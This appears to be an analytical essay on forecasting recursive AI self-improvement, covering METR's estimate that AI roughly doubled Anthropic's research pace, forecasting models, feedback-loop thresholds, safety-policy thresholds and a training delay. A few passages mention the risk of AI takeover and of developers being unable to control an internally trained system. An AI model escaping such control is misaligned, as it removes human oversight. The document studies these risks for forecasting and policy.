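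The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the filtered paths is February 2027. The group also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulation filtered to match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much each index point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
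| Extrapolating how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour productivity | mid-2028 |

(The first pair of dates depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs, and the second on how much AI was already helping a year earlier.)

Before the assessment, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was the end of 2028. Afterwards, all the forecasters expected it in 2027 if companies didn't deliberately slow down, and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

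The methods agree fairly well but aren't independent. The extrapolation of research taste is a simplified version of the full model, and several of the others use Anthropic's reports about its own work. Most extend a trend without letting further automation speed it up, so they could be too slow for the same reason. All of the methods could also be too fast if the trend of one unusual year doesn't last.

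After filtering, the simulation matches the measured speed-up of 1.7 as closely as the group chooses, because the group discards every path that doesn't. A model with different equations would match it too if a few of its paths reached the right level. The prediction was the distribution published in August, and it did badly. Suppose a rival model had given a 40 per cent chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7. Observing such a speed-up would raise the odds in favour of the rival more than tenfold, and filtering the first model would not reverse this.

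Filtering is still a reasonable way to update a forecast if the equations are roughly right. It can also reveal when they aren't, because people can check what else the remaining paths imply. The filtered paths did poorly in one respect. When the group also required a speed-up of about 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast dates moved later, because a typical path that reached 1.7 in November had been accelerating faster than that.

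The paths also imply that by September 2026 AI had the research taste of a median human researcher. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training models, though staff reported early signs that it was starting to. Both could be true, since a researcher of median taste might not make such contributions either. Still, this comparison tests the model in a way that the match with 1.7 cannot. The forecast of February 2027 is an even better test, because it will prove right or wrong within months.

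The group looked for reasons why its model had been too slow but reached no strong conclusions. Some evidence was not public when the group made its forecast. On 14 August, two days before the group's update, Benzinga (2026) reported Anthropic's view, given in a risk report, that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast. Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, though Anthropic thought its own central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low.

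Other forecasters had been cautious too. In a METR survey from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. An overall acceleration of about a factor of 2 doesn't yet refute either forecast, but it is closer to a tripling than either group expected.

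Davidson's 2023 rule for how much automation speeds up research did better, as far as one can test it. The rule gives a speed-up between 1.35 and 2.5, depending on the number of AI workers, when applied to the 26 per cent of research and development work that AI was completing at Anthropic in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 2.4 for software, which is within that range. This is weak support for a task-based model, because the range is wide and completing work under supervision is not quite the same as automating a task.

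### Code, surveys and a randomised trial

Anthropic's published measures of AI's contribution are much larger than METR's. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware lists other figures from the company. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that engineers merged, and it succeeded at 76 per cent of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a test of speeding up training code, the gain rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview.

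In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa used a standard economic formula to estimate how much a rise in code output increases research productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and code output rises eightfold, their productivity rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The factor falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa warns that AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. If it needs twice as many lines, the true increase in code is only fourfold, and the formula gives a twofold rise in productivity.

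Staff estimates are larger. In April 2026, Anthropic employees reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. In informal polls in October, they estimated about twelve times for the best internal model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the April figure, if taken literally, would mean the company would be indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely.

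Tadepalli's rule allows these reports to be compared with METR's estimates. An overall speed-up of 1.2 in May requires software to advance 1.4 times as fast, which takes about 1.8 times as much research labour if computing follows its old trend. This increase in labour is less than half of what employees had reported in April and close to Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7, which Kokotajlo had taken into account. A twelvefold gain in labour would have made overall progress about 2.5 times as fast, compared with the 1.7 that METR's figures imply for October.

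Employees can sincerely overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it cited its earlier research on such errors and concluded that the company's staff survey was little evidence about the level of risk. It also objected to the survey's small sample and to how Anthropic had framed the questions.

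The trial is now out of date. A follow-up found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR thinks is probably too low. Some developers who expected AI to help them a great deal declined to take part or held back the tasks where it would help most, because they might have had to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The most enthusiastic users of AI were therefore the most likely to be missing, and this problem will get worse as AI improves. METR also notes that trial results can be hard to convert into the quantities forecasters care about. For example, a developer who finishes a task sooner may still have to wait for a training run.

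The randomised trial, the surveys and the benchmarks measure different things. The trial compares the same people with and without AI, but on tasks that are not AI research. The surveys cover the right people and work, but depend on respondents' impressions. METR's benchmark comparison captures the final result of all the research at one company, but cannot separate AI's contribution from other causes without further judgement.

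In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (listed in METR's *Notes* for August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked outside the companies, using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Counting discoveries avoids relying on people's estimates of their own productivity. However, only the algorithms records bear directly on whether AI improves AI, and even there an unweighted count treats minor and major improvements alike.

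### A speed-up and a self-sustaining loop

A pace that doubles and then holds steady would be a large change, but not self-sustaining acceleration. METR compared average rates before and after October 2025, while Anthropic was hiring and adding computing power, so its result does not show whether the pace would keep rising with staff and hardware fixed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) shows that a naive extrapolation of METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

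Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he previously thought, because a moderate rise in capability brought a lot of extra labour. The evidence on the second stage changed his mind only a little. The pace of progress roughly doubled without stalling for lack of computing, which rules out the most severe bottlenecks, but milder ones might appear later. On the third stage, he notes that some of the acceleration may have come from progress getting easier, as with reinforcement learning. He concludes that full automation of AI research is considerably closer than he thought, and that an explosion afterwards is moderately more likely.

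*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's growing supply of chips limits what we can conclude from this finding too, because a company that keeps buying computing power might not meet the bottleneck that would stop a feedback loop on fixed hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues published their calibration in September 2026, two months before METR's assessment. They compared a threshold of about 15 per cent more research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index with an actual gain of about 9 per cent per point. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. To calculate the 9 per cent, they took the fourfold productivity that Anthropic's employees reported in April 2026, assumed that AI had given no benefit in February 2025, and spread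 the gain over the 16 points between the best Claude model of February 2025 and Opus 4.8.

The estimate is rough, and most of its flaws make it too high. It relies on employees' own reports and combines a figure for one model, Mythos Preview, with another model's score. It also treats a gain in labour as an equal gain in research effort, though research needs computing power too.

Later figures allow some similar calculations. On METR's graph, as dprkay reads it, Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, which makes the earlier pace about 15. If Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch AI's, the gains for each point are:

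| Evidence | Gain | Points | Gain per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity reported in April 2026, compared with none in early 2025 | 4-fold | 16 | 9% |
| Rise in reported productivity from 1.25 to 4 over seven months | 3.2-fold | about 16 | 8% |
| Rise in reported productivity from 4 in April to 12 in October | 3-fold | about 15 | 8% |
| Software speed-up implied by METR's estimates, over one year | 2.4-fold | about 29 | 3% |

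(For the second row, Lifland and colleagues judged that Mythos Preview was ahead of trend, so that seven months brought about a year's normal progress.)

None of these is near 15 per cent. The last row understates the gain in research effort, because researchers duplicate each other's work and ideas get harder to find, but allowing for both would only roughly double it. The first three rows overstate the gain, and fall to 4 or 5 per cent with labour's exponent of 0.55 in Tadepalli's rule, even if employees' reports are accurate. So the autumn's evidence of a twofold acceleration does not overturn the finding that the loop was too weak to sustain itself.

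The threshold is less certain than the gains. With Ho's faster figure for software progress, it falls to about 7 per cent, which is below the reported gains in labour but above the adjusted ones. The threshold may also be too low. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research compute devoted to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort has achieved less than they assumed, and the threshold should be higher.

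An average over a year or more can also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues expect each further point of capability to be more useful than the last, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The kind of work AI does shows some signs of this. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

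The 15 per cent test also covers only the software loop, in which feedback comes through better algorithms. The fuller model in the same paper adds feedback through chips and data, which the revenue from more capable models helps pay for. Progress at a company like Anthropic could therefore keep accelerating for some time even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, as long as investors and customers keep paying for the hardware.

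## How did estimation change the disagreement and the decisions?

For several weeks in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson reasoned from farming and industry, which transformed the economy without any one farm or factory taking over, because the techniques spread. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped in the 1960s that his team's tools would help it build better tools. The tools were good, but the team did not leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky replied that people had still done nearly all the thinking, so the feedback from better tools was too weak to count. He preferred to compare AI to evolution, in which fairly small differences between human and chimpanzee brains had enormous consequences. Hanson had growth rates for his historical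 eras, but neither man could show which past case AI would resemble.

The trading firm Jane Street hosted a live debate between them in 2011. It planned a follow-up for October 2026, according to a notice that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published with *Noam Brown*. The new panelists were Daniel Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla, who all forecast or measure AI progress.

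### Shared equations, different inputs

By 2026, people who disagreed about an intelligence explosion often used the same equations. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argued that the feedback loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He cited the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but their figures (a threshold of 15 per cent per index point and an actual gain of about 9 per cent) imply that it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

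METR's later figures imply 3 to 6 per cent, so the loop would have to be 2.5 to 5 times stronger, which is between the two earlier answers. In 2008, no measurement could have fallen between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions.

Erdil and Kokotajlo were also closer than expected when they debated on Patel's podcast in November. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. To move from 20 to 50 per cent, Erdil would need to see evidence that is four times as likely if such an explosion is coming as if it isn't.

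The table lists evidence that would count against each position. The last two entries follow from the forecasts, while the others are close to what the authors write.

| Who | Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Software alone could produce an explosion | Useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, or r is below 1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | The loop does not yet sustain itself | Each index point adds more than about 15 per cent to research effort |
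| Naam | The loop is 5 to 10 times too weak | Better data that reveal a stronger loop, or a breakthrough |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence will probably arrive in 2027 | 2027 ends without it |
| Erdil | The median date for full automation is 2040 | AI takes over AI research within a year or two |

Time alone will test Kokotajlo's forecast. Testing the first three positions requires records that only AI companies have.

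### Disagreements about framing

Some disputes continued because people were still asking different questions. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks "fast" and "slow" takeoff are bad concepts and wishes that debates relied on them less. Paul Christiano defined them in 2018 by how quickly world output doubles, but people can't use that definition to settle a dispute until takeoff is well under way.

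The word "timelines" is also ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people might be forecasting, from the first AI system with a given capability to the point when human decisions no longer make a difference. Two forecasters can give dates years apart without disagreeing if one means the automation of AI research and the other means visible effects on the economy.

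Cunningham and colleagues build this distinction into their model by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful to the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities enter the feedback loop, so progress in algorithms could accelerate while growth in broad capabilities and output did not. In November, Patel asked Christiano why AI revenue growth was slowing if METR was right that progress had doubled, and the model offers one possible answer.

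Other disagreements have little to do with growth rates, so even a perfect estimate of r would not help settle them. Erdil and Kokotajlo differ on how well future AI systems would treat people if the systems far outnumbered them, and on how reassuring it is that current systems are fairly nice.

### What changed people's minds in November 2026?

On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Eleven days later, Paul Christiano said there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of AI taking over during that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. Christiano heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and had argued in 2018 that a slow takeoff was more likely.

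METR's measurement is the most likely cause of this change. Christiano said these possibilities had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks", and Mowshowitz counts Christiano's predictions among the reactions to METR's report. But Christiano had also recently joined OpenAI's board (he spoke as a private citizen), so he may have had other reasons. He gave the one-in-three figure as a rough personal judgement, and METR's measurement does not imply that number or any other.

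An undated description of a Limitless Podcast episode gives Patel's earlier view as a 60 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. In a November essay on recursive self-improvement, he forecast superintelligence by 2030. Superintelligence is normally the more demanding milestone, so his timeline had shortened.

Direct experience of AI does not seem to have been the main reason Patel changed his forecast. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he uses AI every day. He had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they can't learn as people do, and he still thinks it "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. His new forecast appears to depend on an argument about what happens once AI improves AI. One of his readers, who also uses AI daily at work, objected that he himself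 was seeing nothing like what Patel described.

Cotra combined a measurement with a model to estimate how much faster researchers must be working to produce the doubling. Since software is only one source of progress, it would have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, so she raised the estimate to about 10. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported informally. She called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. The match between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because her range is wide and Tadepalli's calculation, which allows for the growth in computing, explains the same doubling with a much smaller gain in labour.

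Mowshowitz was surprised that the estimate surprised anyone. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for its model Opus 5.5, and people at the leading companies had been saying for months that progress was accelerating. If he is right, the fact that an outside organisation had checked the number mattered at least as much as the number itself. That was a sensible reason for people to update their views, since companies may gain from exaggerating their progress. He also worries that some people overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the probability of AI that can fully automate AI research by then at somewhat below 50 per cent.

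### The sceptics' case

Five weeks before METR's report, Naam wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. METR then found one, although a single doubling in pace is not the runaway growth he was mainly arguing against.

His other arguments hold up better. He thinks real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, large increases in AI use bring sharply diminishing returns, and developers need exponentially more resources to maintain the pace of progress. He also suggests they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. In Cotra's calculation, too, the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. They disagree about whether that help will grow faster than the difficulty of research, and one year of data from one company can't settle this.

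Naam expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, takes no position on whether there will be an explosion and doubts that the question matters much in practice. He thinks AI will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most respects either way.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue instead in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. A hospital or a bank has to change its procedures, staff and legal responsibilities before it benefits from a better model, and doubling the speed of AI research does not make those changes any faster. Chan and colleagues partly agree, noting that even generally superhuman AI might not accelerate technology much,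 because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

The argument is strong for effects that depend on customers adopting AI, and METR's result is barely relevant to it there, because METR measured progress inside a developer. The argument is weaker for effects that need no adoption, such as an AI company using a new model for research as soon as it works. Christiano also argues that people might be unable to control a system that developers had trained entirely inside a data centre, and such a system could be dangerous before any customer had bought it.

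### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic turned an estimate of acceleration into a rule in its safety policy. In the version effective from July 2026, as Cotra summarises it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that AI caused the increase, rather than growth in computing or other inputs.

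METR had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up below a factor of 2, but Brinsa quotes the private version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thought it already had.

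Nobody can say with confidence which of them is right, because the threshold of 2 is well inside the range of uncertainty. If the uncertainty around METR's main estimate of 1.9 is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 40 per cent. METR also compared the past year with an earlier average, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace. Comparing with the fastest pace would make the multiple smaller if progress was uneven.

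The rule allows for this uncertainty fairly well. The words "expect" and "plausible" mean that Anthropic does not have to prove a doubling before it acts, which is appropriate for an early warning because a late alarm could do far more harm than a false one. The public statement in August allowed for the uncertainty less well because it left out the real chance that the factor was above 2, and "about 2" would have been more informative.

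Outsiders also have to take much of the judgement on trust. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the published assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

### Requests for data

Better data would narrow these ranges, and two groups of researchers have listed what they need. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish three things above all:

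- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the company;
- how research spending divides among people, data, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers;
- how much AI contributes directly, such as its share of technical advances.

The second item sets the weight of each input, which can decide whether an estimate falls above or below the threshold. Ho and Whitfill give computing two-thirds of the weight and estimate r for OpenAI at 0.96. If staff had two-thirds instead, the same growth rates would give 1.12. Total spending alone would not be enough, because wages rise while the price of computing falls quickly, and no standard price index covers that combination.

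Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures to officials and independent auditors. The proposed reports would also cover signs that an explosion has begun and incidents involving internal AI systems. They argue that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies or don't specify what companies must report. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI are co-authors, so the idea has support from senior people at two of the companies concerned.

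Confidential reporting seems more realistic than publication for the most valuable figures. Cunningham and colleagues put algorithmic progress first on their list, and Anthropic removed estimates of it from METR's published assessment.

Asking for data is the use of these estimates that depends least on any one of them being right. It makes sense whether r is 0.8 or 1.9, and the case for it is strongest when nobody knows which. Chan and colleagues also call for preparations to pace or constrain automated research. This proposal depends on an explosion being reasonably likely, or on its consequences being so severe that even a small chance would justify preparing.

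### The six-week training delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

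The AI Futures Project estimated the effects the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these medians:

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
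| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The first figure is small because research continues during the six weeks, and the company can use what it learns when training starts. The waiting periods have larger effects because they apply to every new model, so they slow each round of the feedback loop.

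The estimated length of a delay can be much more certain than the dates themselves. That is why the same forecasters can estimate a delay of two or three days when their dates for advanced AI have ranges many years wide. For example, if one simulated path reaches a milestone in 2027 and another in 2035, and the pause moves both back by three days, the estimated delay is three days even though the dates are eight years apart.

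This reasoning accounts for uncertain inputs but not for mistaken equations. If progress depends more on fresh pretraining than the equations assume, the delay could be much longer, up to about six weeks if everything else had to wait for the new model. Lifland himself thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The group's August simulations had also mostly been too slow, which is another reason for caution.

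The estimate is therefore better for comparing policies than for predicting the exact length of a delay. Even if the pause delayed dangerous capabilities five times as long as estimated, it would achieve slightly less than the 14-day wait. The calculation also leaves out any work Anthropic does during the six weeks to make its systems safer or more secure, so it can't show whether the pause is worthwhile overall.

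Lifland's main objection to Amodei's plan is that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China, while Amodei appears to think the right choices at home could be enough. This objection hardly depends on the model, because no plausible error would turn two or three days into years.
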